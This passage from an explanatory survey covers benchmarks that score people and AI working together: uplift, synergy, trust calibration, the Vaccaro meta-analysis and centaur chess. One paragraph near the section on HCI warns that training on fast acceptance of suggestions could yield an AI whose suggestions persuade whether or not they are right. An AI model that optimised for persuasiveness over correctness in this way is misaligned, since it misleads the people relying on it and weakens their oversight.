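The estimated gain also depends on whether the experimenter measures the time share before or after the lawyer gets the AI. Suppose citation-checking takes 10% of her day afterward. If every memo still needs the same amount of checking, then checking used to take about 36% of her day, and her output has risen by 40%. If ε is 2 instead, checking used to take only about 2%, and her output has risen by 8.7%.

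Suppose, in Cunningham's example, that he spends five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours without it. Counting this as 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day would overstate his gain, because he would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews, so they must have been worth less to him than the work he did instead. Cunningham guesses, without offering measurements, that most of the time people save with language models is of this sort, which would explain why large speed-ups on single tasks have not led to equally large gains in output. One test he suggests is to ask people which tasks they would take on with AI and which without it.

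### Measures of learning, trust and control

A person can produce a better memo with AI but learn nothing, or feel that she has lost control of her work. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech, Gavenčiak and Douglas) proposes 13 measures in three groups, only one of which covers the team's results.

| Group | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Team performance | Outcome quality | Accuracy, creativity and usefulness of the result |
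| | Efficiency | Time and resources spent |
| | Robustness | How stable performance is when conditions change |
| | Innovation | Novelty of the solutions |
| Outcomes for the person | Satisfaction | Her experience as a user |
| | Skill enhancement | What she learns and understands |
| | Cognitive load | How much mental effort she has to make |
| | Trust calibration | Whether she relies on the AI when she should |
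| | Agency | Her sense of control |
| Fluency of collaboration | Interaction efficiency | Effort spent on communicating and taking turns |
| | Shared awareness | Common ground and mutual understanding |
| | Adaptability | Response to the partner's needs |
| | Error resilience | Recovery from mistakes and misunderstandings |

Trust calibration shows why some of these quantities need careful definitions. Suppose an AI makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right. One lawyer accepts exactly those 80. Another accepts 80 at random, of which 64 are right on average. Both lawyers' acceptance rates match the AI's accuracy, but only the first lawyer knows when to trust the AI. Evaluators therefore have to record whether each decision to accept or reject was correct.

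Researchers who study how people use computers have questionnaires and other tested methods for measuring trust, mental effort and shared awareness. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these will work for a public leaderboard, because the methods rely on surveys, trained observers or people thinking aloud, and hundreds of teams may take part remotely and anonymously. An evaluator could instead infer trust from the logs, for example from how quickly someone accepts a suggestion. But a quick acceptance might reflect boredom or expertise, so someone would first have to check that acceptance speed measures trust.

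The 13 measures also don't produce a single winner unless someone decides how much each one counts. Kulveit and colleagues would choose and weight the measures according to how the person and the AI work together, which they divide into four types of collaboration.

In real-time co-creation, the person and the AI build something together, like two programmers sharing a screen. Evaluators should look at how smoothly they take turns and whether the person can stay focused. In asynchronous assistance, the AI might draft a document that the person edits later. Turn-taking matters little here, and evaluators should instead measure how much the result improves and how easy the draft is to revise.

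In decision support, the AI recommends and the person decides, as with the hotel reviews. Kulveit and colleagues would measure whether the person trusts the right recommendations, improves the outcome when overriding the AI, and still feels in charge. In oversight and monitoring, the AI decides and the person supervises it. The important quantities are then the share of errors the person catches and how long they can stay attentive. A test of a few minutes is a poor measure of attention, which tends to fail after hours in which nothing goes wrong.

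Kulveit and colleagues also sketch a first benchmark combining several of these measures. Its tasks would be real problems reported by users or developers of open-source software. Participants would work on them under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, both together in real time, and both together asynchronously. The benchmark would therefore yield a human-alone score, an AI-alone score, and a team score for each way of working together. Evaluators would count the problems solved, time the work, check the quality of the code, and record whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions.

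To measure learning, evaluators would test participants on separate problems, without AI, before and after the session. Practice alone could raise the second score, so the group that worked without AI needs to take both tests too. If that group improves from 50 to 60 while the AI group improves from 50 to 53, the AI group has learned something, but less than it would have learned by working without AI.

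## The argument for scoring teams, premise by premise

The case for centaur evaluations comes mainly from two position papers, one by Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) and one by Kulveit, Leech, Gavenčiak and Douglas (2026). They share an argument with four premises:

1. Benchmarks influence what AI developers build.
2. Parity benchmarks push developers towards AI that replaces people.
3. Team benchmarks would push developers towards AI that complements people.
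4. People are better off with AI that complements them.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson want an economy in which human labour remains relevant. Kulveit and colleagues also want AI with what they call prosocial capabilities, such as asking useful questions and helping people learn, and they worry about people losing influence over their own affairs. This is a difference of emphasis, since Haupt and Brynjolfsson also want to measure whether AI is helpful and understandable. But the difference would matter if human labour lost most of its economic value anyway, because a person with no job to protect might still want an AI that explains itself and leaves decisions to her.

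### Whether benchmarks steer developers

Kulveit and colleagues cite only a 2015 paper on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, for the general claim that benchmarks steer AI progress. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) makes the same claim, but its data are benchmark results, which cannot show why researchers chose to work on a problem.

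There are some historical examples. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts that in the 1960s chess led AI researchers to concentrate on searching deep trees of possible moves, because that won games. From 1993 to 1998, the US standards institute NIST spent over $6.5 million on a facial-recognition challenge called FERET to attract researchers to a subject that interested the Department of Defense. The paper also credits ImageNet with making the current deep-learning movement possible. None of these cases isolates the effect of the test. FERET came with government money, and ImageNet supplied a huge set of training images as well as a score.

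There is better evidence from outside AI that people work towards whatever number others judge them by. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, point to research on managers, teachers, doctors and police. They then build a mathematical model of an AI lab that responds to a benchmark in the same way. In the simplest case, the lab puts effort *a* into a skill, gains *va* because the benchmark gives that skill a weight of *v*, and pays a cost of *ca*²/2. Its best choice is

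a = v / c,

so doubling the weight doubles the effort. The model assumes that benchmarks steer the lab and does not measure how strongly.

The model also leaves out customers. If customers value the skill at *u*, the lab's best choice of effort becomes (*v* + *u*)/*c*. Let *c* be 1. If *u* is 9 and *v*, the benchmark's weight, is 1, dropping the skill from the benchmark reduces effort from 10 to 9. If *u* is 1 and *v* is 9, effort falls from 10 to 1. The case for steering depends on which of these is closer to the truth, and Kulveit and colleagues give no estimate.

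Some data suggest that money matters a good deal. For *JobBench* (2026), Li, Feng and colleagues had a language model match about 2,900 research papers and 2,100 startups to 35 occupations. The share of startups was 4.6 percentage points higher than the share of papers for customer service and 4.4 points higher for financial management, which the researchers attribute to startups going where the money is. For the work of computer scientists, the share of papers was 20.5 points higher.

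A company's product can also shape its benchmark. OpenAI sells AI for professional work and built GDPval to measure such work, so a match between the two doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmark shaped the product. A stronger test would compare skills a new benchmark covers with similar skills it leaves out, before and after its release. If the covered skills improved faster at several labs, the benchmark would be a likely cause.

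### What solo tests reward

Haupt says on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page that if researchers measure how language models do on human tasks, they will make the models better at those tasks and not at working with people. As a result, he says, "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily."

But an AI that does a task well alone is often also more useful to a person. A lawyer gets more from an AI that knows eight of the ten legal points than from one that knows three. In the calculation based on GDPval, the more often a model beat the expert, the sooner she would have finished with its help. A developer who cares only about a parity benchmark may therefore build a better assistant without intending to.

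However, an AI's performance alone only loosely predicts how well people perform with it. In *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering benchmark questions with AI, the correlation between the AI's accuracy alone and people's accuracy with it was about 0.45, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation between questions. In Wongchamcharoen and colleagues' experiments, on five of seven tasks the model that did best alone was not the best assistant, although the models were assisting another language model rather than a person.

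Kulveit and colleagues list several skills that solo tests rarely measure: asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty, adapting to what a particular user wants, and teaching the user something. Most benchmarks reward a confident, definite answer, and a model gains nothing by asking a question if nobody is there to reply. They also cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate AI was not the best teammate. These points support a weaker premise than the original one. Parity benchmarks neglect some of what makes a good partner, but much of what they reward is also useful in a partner.

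### A high team score with nothing left for the person to do

Suppose evaluators switch to team scores and developers respond. In the earlier example, a person scored 40 without AI, 72 with model Q and 65 with model P. Alone, Q scored 70 and P scored 30. Q's developer improves it until it scores 95 alone. The person can no longer add anything, so the team score is also 95. P's developer instead teaches P to make better use of the person's corrections, and their team score rises to 80.

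Q wins the team benchmark by 15 points and uplift by the same margin (55 against 40). A leaderboard based on either measure would reward the developer who made the person unnecessary. Uplift does show when a model makes people perform worse than they would without AI, but not whether the person was needed.

Synergy gives the opposite ranking, with 40 for P and zero for Q. Kulveit and colleagues define team evaluation around synergy, so this objection affects their proposal less than it affects a proposal to rank models by team score. But a developer can raise synergy by making a model worse at working alone. To prevent this, evaluators could compare each team with the best AI from any developer. At their original scores, P's team would get −5 on this measure and Q's would get 2. Q's developer would then gain nothing by weakening it, as long as a rival model also scored 70 alone. But this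 measure makes P look useless, even though P makes far better use of her time.

Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. By that definition, an AI complements a person if an extra minute of her time adds more to the score with the AI than without it:

∂fᵢ(K, L)/∂L > ∂f(0, L)/∂L.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab recommends reporting the left-hand side, the marginal value of human time with the AI. The right-hand side is needed to judge whether that value is high or low. For P and Q at their original scores, the points gained per minute are:

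| Period | Person alone | With P | With Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 minutes | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Minutes 15 to 60 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Second hour | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Q makes her time less valuable throughout. P makes it less valuable in the first hour, when she could have picked up easy points herself, but about 50% more valuable in the second. So between one hour and two, uplift grows from 25 to 30 with P and shrinks from 32 to 24 with Q. An evaluator can therefore check for complementarity by measuring uplift at two time limits and seeing whether it grows.

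Evaluators would have to report this measure alongside the team score, because an AI that does nothing has an uplift of zero at every time limit and so beats Q.

| Quantity | If the AI learns to do everything alone | If the developer weakens only the AI's solo work |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | Rises | Stays the same |
| Uplift | Rises | Stays the same |
| Synergy | Falls to zero | Can rise |
| Synergy against the best AI from any developer | Falls to zero | Rises only if no rival is as good |
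| Growth of uplift with more human time | Turns negative | Stays the same, unless measured from zero minutes |

The other measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as what the person learns and how much control she feels, also give some protection. If Q writes the whole memo, she probably learns little. But that affects the ranking only if evaluators give learning enough weight to offset Q's better memo.

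A list of tasks that still need a person is also a list of what to automate next, and none of these quantities deals with this problem. The post *cyborg evals* recommends using team tests in this way. It proposes comparing a model working alone with a person using the same model, and plotting the gap over time to forecast when AI will fully automate a field. Its example is chess, where it says teams were better than programs alone from 2005 to 2007 and had no advantage from 2017 onwards.

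Transcripts make the list more useful to a developer who wants to automate the work, because they record what the person did that the AI could not. Kulveit and colleagues urge researchers to publish annotated logs of successful and failed sessions. Developers could use these logs to build better partners or to train an AI that takes over the person's part. They could use results from benchmarks such as *CentaurEval* (2025), which isolate what collaboration adds, in the same ways. Evaluators could keep the logs and task-level results private, but team tests would then be much less informative. But parity benchmarks already show which tasks AI fails at, so the extra risk comes mainly from the detail about how people succeed.

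Team benchmarks may also have less influence because their scores are noisier. In the model by Haupt and colleagues, the best weight for a single benchmark item is

v = xw / (x + rs),

where *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how readily the lab can improve it, *s* is the variance of the score, and *r* is how much the lab dislikes risk. If x, w and r are all 1, an item with a variance of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.91, and an item with a variance of 1 gets only 0.5. People differ in skill and effort, so a team task will often deserve less weight than an equally valuable solo task. Testing more people reduces this part of the noise.

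### Who gains from complements

Brynjolfsson argued that workers keep their bargaining power when AI complements them. Kulveit and colleagues add that complementary technology tends to raise productivity and can raise wages and employment, while technology that replaces labour can lower wages and widen inequality.

Replacement has benefits too. Brynjolfsson himself lists soaring productivity and more leisure among the possible gains from human-like AI, and customers gain if a service becomes cheaper. Workers do not always object to it. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, found that workers were generally positive about handing tasks to AI agents, especially repetitive tasks of little value.

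Complementary AI can also leave some workers worse off. If AI lets each of ten lawyers write twice as many memos and clients want no more memos than before, the firm needs only five lawyers. If lower prices attract enough new clients, it may keep all ten. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* argues that if children with AI could produce as much as an experienced engineer, engineers' pay would probably fall. The post suggests that AI currently widens the gap between more and less skilled people instead. A large uplift on a test therefore doesn't show whether workers will end up worse off, which depends on demand and on who else gets the same uplift.

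### Tasks that workers want to hand over

Li and colleagues propose a different remedy in JobBench, which still tests AI working alone but on tasks that people say they want to delegate. They start from Shao and colleagues' survey, in which more than 1,500 workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to take over duties in their own occupations. They selected occupations with an average above 3 and ranked these by total wages, so economic value still plays a part in the selection. The resulting benchmark has 130 tasks in 35 occupations.

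Reporters, for example, most wanted help checking facts against reference material. In GDPval's task, the AI gets a prepared packet of sources and has to produce an edited article. In JobBench's task, it has to compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, find where contamination exceeded the limits, and identify the communities at risk.

Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria on average, grouped into chains of reasoning. The AI gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so it gains nothing by reaching the right figure through a wrong inference. A language model grades the answers. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on the harder half of the tasks, at 45.9%.

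Li and colleagues describe their aim as "enhancement, not replacement", but JobBench has no human participant and does not measure whether workers become more productive or satisfied. It scores AI on automating the parts of a job that workers like least. Whether this automation is good for workers depends on how much of the job is left. A reporter who no longer has to check documents can spend longer on interviews, but data entry keyers, whom JobBench also covers, may have little else to do. Li and colleagues warn that others could misuse the benchmark as evidence that AI is ready to replace workers.

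The researchers also ran several AI agents on each candidate task and kept it only if the agents together met more than 90% of its scoring rules. This removes tasks with impossible or badly written criteria, but it also removes any task that workers badly want to delegate and no current AI can do.

The same survey shows how far ordinary benchmarks are from what workers want. Haupt and colleagues used a language model to match questions from OLMES, a standard set of multiple-choice benchmarks, to the kinds of work they resemble. Only 6% of the matches, weighted by strength, were to work where people welcome AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. Another 27% to 29% were to work where they want little or no AI. The comparison is rough, since a school physics question only distantly resembles anyone's job. The comparison also counts only workers' preferences. Still, it shows that choosing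 different tasks and adding people to the test are separate reforms, and evaluators could do both.

### Helpfulness requires someone to help

Another argument for team tests would hold even if benchmarks had no effect on developers. A law firm would still want to know whether an AI helps its lawyers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out that this is hard to measure with solo tests, as is whether a user can understand the AI's explanations and check its work.

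An evaluator could test whether an AI's explanations are useful by giving 100 lawyers an AI-written memo that contains a mistake, and giving a random half of them an explanation of the AI's reasoning too. If more lawyers in that half find the mistake, the explanation is useful. If fewer do, it has made a wrong answer more convincing. Experts could rate the explanation as clear and accurate in either case, so their ratings would not show which effect it had.

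*ChatBench* shows that solo scores can mislead someone choosing a model. A large gap between two models' solo scores could become much smaller when people used the models. In some cases, people with AI did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than the AI alone.

Safety researchers already accept this reasoning in one area, testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Kulveit and colleagues observe that in these tests researchers are in effect testing a human-AI team, and that looking only at the AI would greatly underestimate the danger.

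Solo tests can still measure some of what a good partner needs, such as whether the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They are also the right way to test whether a self-driving car can drive, but testing whether a passenger can take over in time has to involve a person. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to keep solo benchmarks for quick screening, use simulated people while developing a way of working together, and reserve tests with real people mainly for systems close to release. Cost and the variability of human participants are among the main practical objections to testing with people, and this plan limits the cost.

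### Whether this is AI research

Some researchers might object that working with people belongs to human-computer interaction (HCI) and distracts from the core problems of AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that building AI that works well with people requires advances in AI itself, including systems that adapt to their users, explain themselves and learn from new kinds of human feedback. They also argue that intelligence is often easiest to see in interaction. Their first reply is stronger because it identifies technical problems that need solving whichever field they belong to.

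A related objection is that centaur evaluation is just human-computer interaction (HCI) research, so AI researchers should borrow HCI's methods instead of developing new ones. This objection has considerable merit, as the careful design of the mouse experiments shows. Kulveit and colleagues answer that HCI's surveys and trained observers would not work for a large public leaderboard.

They also think that putting people into the AI's training process departs further from HCI. AI developers might train a model to maximize a team score, whereas a company that redesigns a menu after a user study does not train the menu to maximize the study's score. If developers used quick acceptance of suggestions as a sign of trust, training could produce an AI whose suggestions are persuasive whether or not they are right. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that before researchers train an AI on a signal from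 the logs, they must check that it measures what they think it does. They treat this problem as unsolved but do not think it blocks their proposal. A strong team benchmark would give developers a reason to improve team performance, and they could do so with new training methods, by changing the software around the model, or by steering its output as it runs.

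## Whether a team beats its better member

A team can achieve synergy, meaning it beats both of its members, only if the person is right in some cases where the AI is wrong and the team can tell which cases those are. Identifying those cases becomes much harder as the AI improves.

### Choosing between two answers

Take a test of yes-or-no questions on which a person alone gets 70% right and an AI alone gets 80%, and assume that their errors are independent. Both are then right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the questions and both are wrong on 6%. They disagree on the remaining 38%, where the AI is right in 24% and the person in 14%. If the team picks the right answer in a share *q* of these disagreements, its score is

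0.56 + 0.38*q*.

The team beats the AI only if *q* is above 0.24/0.38, or 63%, which is the share she would get right by always siding with the AI. If she chose by tossing a coin, the team would score 75%, halfway between the two solo scores.

If the AI's accuracy rises to 98%, it and the person disagree on 30.8% of the questions, but the person is right and the AI wrong on only 1.4% of all questions. The team therefore has to pick the right answer in about 95% of disagreements to match the AI alone. Even perfect choices would raise the score only from 98% to 99.4%, compared with 80% to 94% with the weaker AI.

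The same person can therefore raise one AI's score and lower a better AI's score without getting any worse herself. Say she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements where she is right and in a tenth of those where she is wrong. With the first AI, she adds 7 points to its score and takes away 2.4, so the team scores 84.6%. With the second, she adds 0.7 points and takes away 2.9, so the team scores 95.8%, which is 11 points higher than the first team but about two points lower than the second AI would score alone.

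The model leaves out discussion, which on an open-ended task can lead to something that was in neither side's answer.

### Shared mistakes

People and AI systems tend to find the same questions hard, so their errors are rarely independent. In the next table, the solo scores stay at 70% and 80%, and only the share of questions both get right changes.

| Both right | Only the AI right | Only the person right | Disagreements the team must get right to beat the AI | Best possible team score |
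|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | over 60% | 100% |
| 56% (independent) | 24% | 14% | over 63% | 94% |
| 65% | 15% | 5% | over 75% | 85% |
| 70% | 10% | 0% | impossible | 80% |

In the last row, the AI gets everything right that the person does, so she has nothing to add.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and ran five image-recognition networks on the same 4,800 images. The correlation between a person's judgments and a network's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A network could therefore be a better partner for a person than a second person, even if the network was less accurate than the second person. But this was true only when the network and the person it was paired with had similar accuracy.

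Nobody in the experiment saw a network's answer. A statistical formula combined the answers afterwards, so the results show how much information a pair has, which a real person might use badly. Steyvers and colleagues also compared mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of networks, which is a different test from synergy. Their results do show that knowing each side's confidence and typical errors helps when the two disagree. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs got 63.6% right when the formula used only the answers and 74.8% when it also used this information.

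People may not allow for shared mistakes at all. A lawyer who reads the same textbook that the AI learned from may take its agreement as a second opinion and so count the textbook twice. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out what this costs. They describe each side by the strength of its evidence, τ, which gives an accuracy of Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If she trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap, the team is the best option only while

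2λ − 1 < τ(AI)/τ(person) < (1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / 4λ.

If a person is right 70% of the time and already has half of the AI's evidence, the team is best until the AI's accuracy reaches about 75%, after which the AI does better alone. If she already has 90% of the evidence, the team is best only while the AI's accuracy is between about 68% and 71%, and below that range she does better alone. If she allowed correctly for the overlap between her evidence and the AI's, the team would never do worse than either member alone, so teams in this model fail because people combine the evidence badly.

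Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from *ChatBench*, in which people answered a question, saw an AI's answer and could then revise their own. The AI was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. People's accuracy rose from 61% to 82% on average. But people with GPT-4o got 85.1% right, which was lower than the 88.4% GPT-4o got alone.

When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they chose its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked the likelier answer, based on the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question, chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of these cases. The rule would have raised the team score to 87.7%, still no higher than GPT-4o alone. With Llama, which scored about the same alone as the team did, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real people, who could read and judge the AI's reasoning when the rule could not. Telling people to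 trust AI more would therefore have helped those working with GPT-4o but hurt those working with Llama.

### The 2024 meta-analysis and its update

The broadest evidence on synergy comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. The studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all used systems older than today's language models. To compare results on different scales, they divided each difference by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure called Hedges' *g*.

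Average uplift was 0.64, and average synergy was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). People usually did better with the AI than without it, but the team usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. Results varied widely between experiments.

| Experiments | Average synergy (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended work) | +0.19 |
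| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons, and its confidence interval, −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero. The data show that teams did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but not that they beat their better member on creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers, much as in the yes-or-no model. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

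The last two rows of the table show the largest difference. The researchers' explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, as with the bird-watchers described earlier. A simpler reason may also contribute, since many people stick with their own answers more often than they should. This pulls the team's score towards the person's solo score, which does little harm when the person is the stronger partner.

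The same researchers' update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. In October 2026 it put average uplift at 0.53 and synergy at −0.35. The synergy figure comes from 54 experiments, and leaving out the eight most unusual changes it to −0.20. The confidence intervals of the old and new estimates overlap, so teams have not clearly got worse, but synergy is still not the normal result with generative AI.

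Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers warn that this might reflect other features of those experiments. They don't report synergy separately for creation tasks, so nobody can yet tell from these data whether the earlier advantage holds for language models. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, it will also tend to lag behind the newest models.

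### When the most accurate AI is not the best partner

If people override the AI in predictable places, a developer can do better by improving it elsewhere. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a person who either accepts the AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the problem herself. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving the problem herself costs λ in effort (not the overlap in the previous model). If she is right with probability *a*, she should accept whenever the AI's confidence is at least

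*a* − λ/(1 + β).

For a person who never errs, with β at 1 and λ at 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Two hypothetical AIs each work through 100 cases with her. The first is confident in 40 cases and gets all of them right. It is unsure about the other 60 and gets 44 of those right, so its accuracy is 84%. She solves the 60 herself, and the team scores 40 + 60 × 0.5 = 70. The second AI is confident in 60 cases and gets all of them right, but it gets only 20 of the other 40 right, so its accuracy is 80%. She solves those 40 herself, and the team scores 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80. The first AI's 44 right answers in the cases it was unsure about add nothing to the team's score, because she never uses them.

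The logic is sound, but the accompanying experiments are weaker. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to maximize the team's expected earnings and simulated the person. Expected earnings usually rose, but actual earnings, calculated from which decisions were right or wrong, fell on all four real-world datasets. On hospital records used to predict deaths, for instance, expected earnings rose from 0.694 to 0.760 per case while actual earnings fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The work shows that a less accurate AI can be the better partner, but its training method did not reliably produce better partners.

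A better AI can also make people careless. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. It also cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. In the yes-or-no model, the person's own answers stay as good as before. But if a real person stops working out her own answers, she no longer disagrees with the AI in the cases where she would have been right.

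### Recent wins and losses

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect lies with help from an AI that was right about 90% of the time. They were right only 76% of the time, even though they could see the AI's accuracy and confidence. They would have done about as well as the AI if they had accepted every verdict.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in sleep recordings with and without AI. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of real arousals found with the share of marks that are correct. The AI alone scored higher than all eight teams, whose scores ran from 0.44 to 0.61. But the answer key came from the dataset on which the AI had trained.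 The researchers also built a second key by combining the professionals' unaided marks with the dataset's.

| Answer key | Professionals alone | AI alone | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the AI's training dataset | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Consensus of the experts | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

With the consensus key, none of the differences was statistically significant. The dataset's own key is biased towards the AI, which had learned the habits of the people who labelled the dataset, and the consensus key is biased towards the professionals, who had helped to write it. The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, so it is doubtful that either key is correct.

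Doctors mostly use the number of arousals per hour. On this measure, teams beat the AI even by the dataset's labels when the professionals first marked a recording alone and then reviewed it with the AI's suggestions and explanations. Professionals who had the AI's help from the start generally did worse than the AI. Kraft and colleagues therefore found that, with the same model and the same people, whether a team beat the AI depended on the answer key, the measure and the order of work.

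In several other recent experiments, people working with an AI did better than either alone, even though the AI was the stronger partner. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns cases in which a court may rule against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers check whether each legal requirement is met. The AI alone did better than unaided reviewers on every requirement, but reviewers with the AI generally did better still. They followed some of its bad advice but caught most of its mistakes.

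In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered 81.7% of questions correctly. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and an ideal choice of the team's best AI would have got about three quarters right. Each team had more than one AI, so part of the person's job was to choose between them, which a test with a single AI does not measure.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) avoided most disagreements by dividing the cases between an AI and people. The AI decided the cases in which it was confident, and people decided the rest, where they were more accurate than the AI. This division scored 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The score rose to 91.3% when the people also saw evidence that an AI had gathered. But as they gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and some other forms of assistance became harmful, so a short test could have been misleading about which help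 to keep.

Being observed can also make a team less likely to beat its better member. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), no worker was more accurate alone than the AI, which was right 85% of the time. With its help, every worker improved and some passed 85%. When others could see how much the workers relied on the AI, about a quarter fewer passed 85%.

### Centaur chess

Chess is the best-known case where people once improved a machine's performance but no longer do. In 1998, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first major match of what he called Advanced Chess, in which each player had a computer to consult. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers seem to have evened out the two players' skill at calculation, though six games is a small sample. Since neither man played against a computer on its own,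 the match isn't evidence for or against synergy.

Freestyle chess tournaments came closer to testing whether a team beats its better member, because entrants could use any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs with three computers won the best-known one, in 2005, against entrants that included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov credited their win to how they worked with the machines. But one winner among many entrants is weak evidence about how well teams do on average.

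It is less clear when people stopped adding anything. *cyborg evals* says 2017, because the program AlphaZero arrived then, and says the advantage was disputed from 2010 until that point, but it cites no source. Others say around 2014. They may disagree partly because strong players often draw, which makes a small advantage very hard to detect. If two thirds of games are drawn and a team scores 51% against a program instead of 50%, it takes over 3,000 games to distinguish that from luck, and nobody is likely to arrange that many slow games with a person in each.

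The yes-or-no model shows why the advantage had to shrink. As programs improved, players had to be right in a growing share of their overrides to gain from them, until the safest policy was never to override. A slower machine or a shorter time limit could have changed when that happened, so even in chess there was probably no single year when people became useless.

### Work with unsettled goals

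In chess, both partners see the whole board and want checkmate. But a client who asks for a memo on leaving a lease early may want to leave, or may want to use the threat of leaving to get the rent reduced. Someone has to find out which before anyone can grade the memo. If the evaluator settles this when writing the prompt, the AI-alone score includes work that a person would normally do, and the measured AI benefit is too low.

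Knowledge that only one partner has can also raise the team's score. Suppose a tenth of cases turn on something the client told only the lawyer. The AI gets 98% of the other cases right but has to guess on these and gets half of them right, so it scores 93.2%. If the lawyer accepts its answers in the other cases and uses what she knows in these, the team can score up to 98.2%. She can do this without remarkable judgment because she knows which cases depend on what the client told her.

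This advantage is not permanent, though, because an AI that talks to the client directly could learn the same facts. The lawyer would then be back to choosing between two answers. People's contribution to such work depends partly on who has access to which information, and a firm can change that access much faster than it can change anyone's skill.

If the law requires a judge to take responsibility for a ruling by signing it, that justifies her role however accurate the AI is. But the requirement doesn't make her decisions better, and if she signs everything unread, she adds no protection against the AI's errors. Testing the judge and the AI together can show whether she catches those errors.

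### When the AI benefit is zero or negative

A negative AI benefit measures how much performance is lost by keeping a person in charge. The loss was 3.3 percentage points for GPT-4o in the *ChatBench* data and about 14 in the lie-detection study. A court or hospital may decide to accept that loss, but it needs to know how large it is. It can then use team scores to look for a way of working that reduces the loss. The AI-alone score can't guide that choice because it is the same for every interface.

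An average score can also obscure the person's purpose, such as catching rare but expensive mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Eighteen of them cost $1,000 each, and two cost $100,000 each, for a total of $218,000. A supervisor catches the two expensive mistakes but wrongly overrides the AI in 40 ordinary cases, at $1,000 each. Accuracy falls from 98% to 94.2%, so the AI benefit is negative, while the cost of mistakes falls to $58,000. A scoring rule based on dollars would have shown a large synergy for the same team. But serious mistakes are rare, so an evaluator may have to plant some in the test to learn whether people catch them.

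The objection that team evaluation will become obsolete as AI improves is therefore right about one use, ranking AIs by synergy on a fixed task. Such a ranking stops being informative once the AI makes almost no mistakes that a person could correct, as happened in chess. Uplift still matters after that to anyone who has to do the task or is responsible for the result, and chess players still use programs to prepare for games they play alone. To know when a synergy ranking has stopped being informative, evaluators have to keep measuring the AI alone as well as the team.

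## Benchmarks that have put people and AI to work together

A benchmark that scores people and AI working together helps someone choose between AI models only if it can rank them differently from a test of each model alone. Researchers began comparing the two rankings in 2022, with mixed results. More recent benchmarks focus on how much a person and an AI improve each other's performance, but they include fewer models tested with real people.

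### Early comparisons of solo and team rankings

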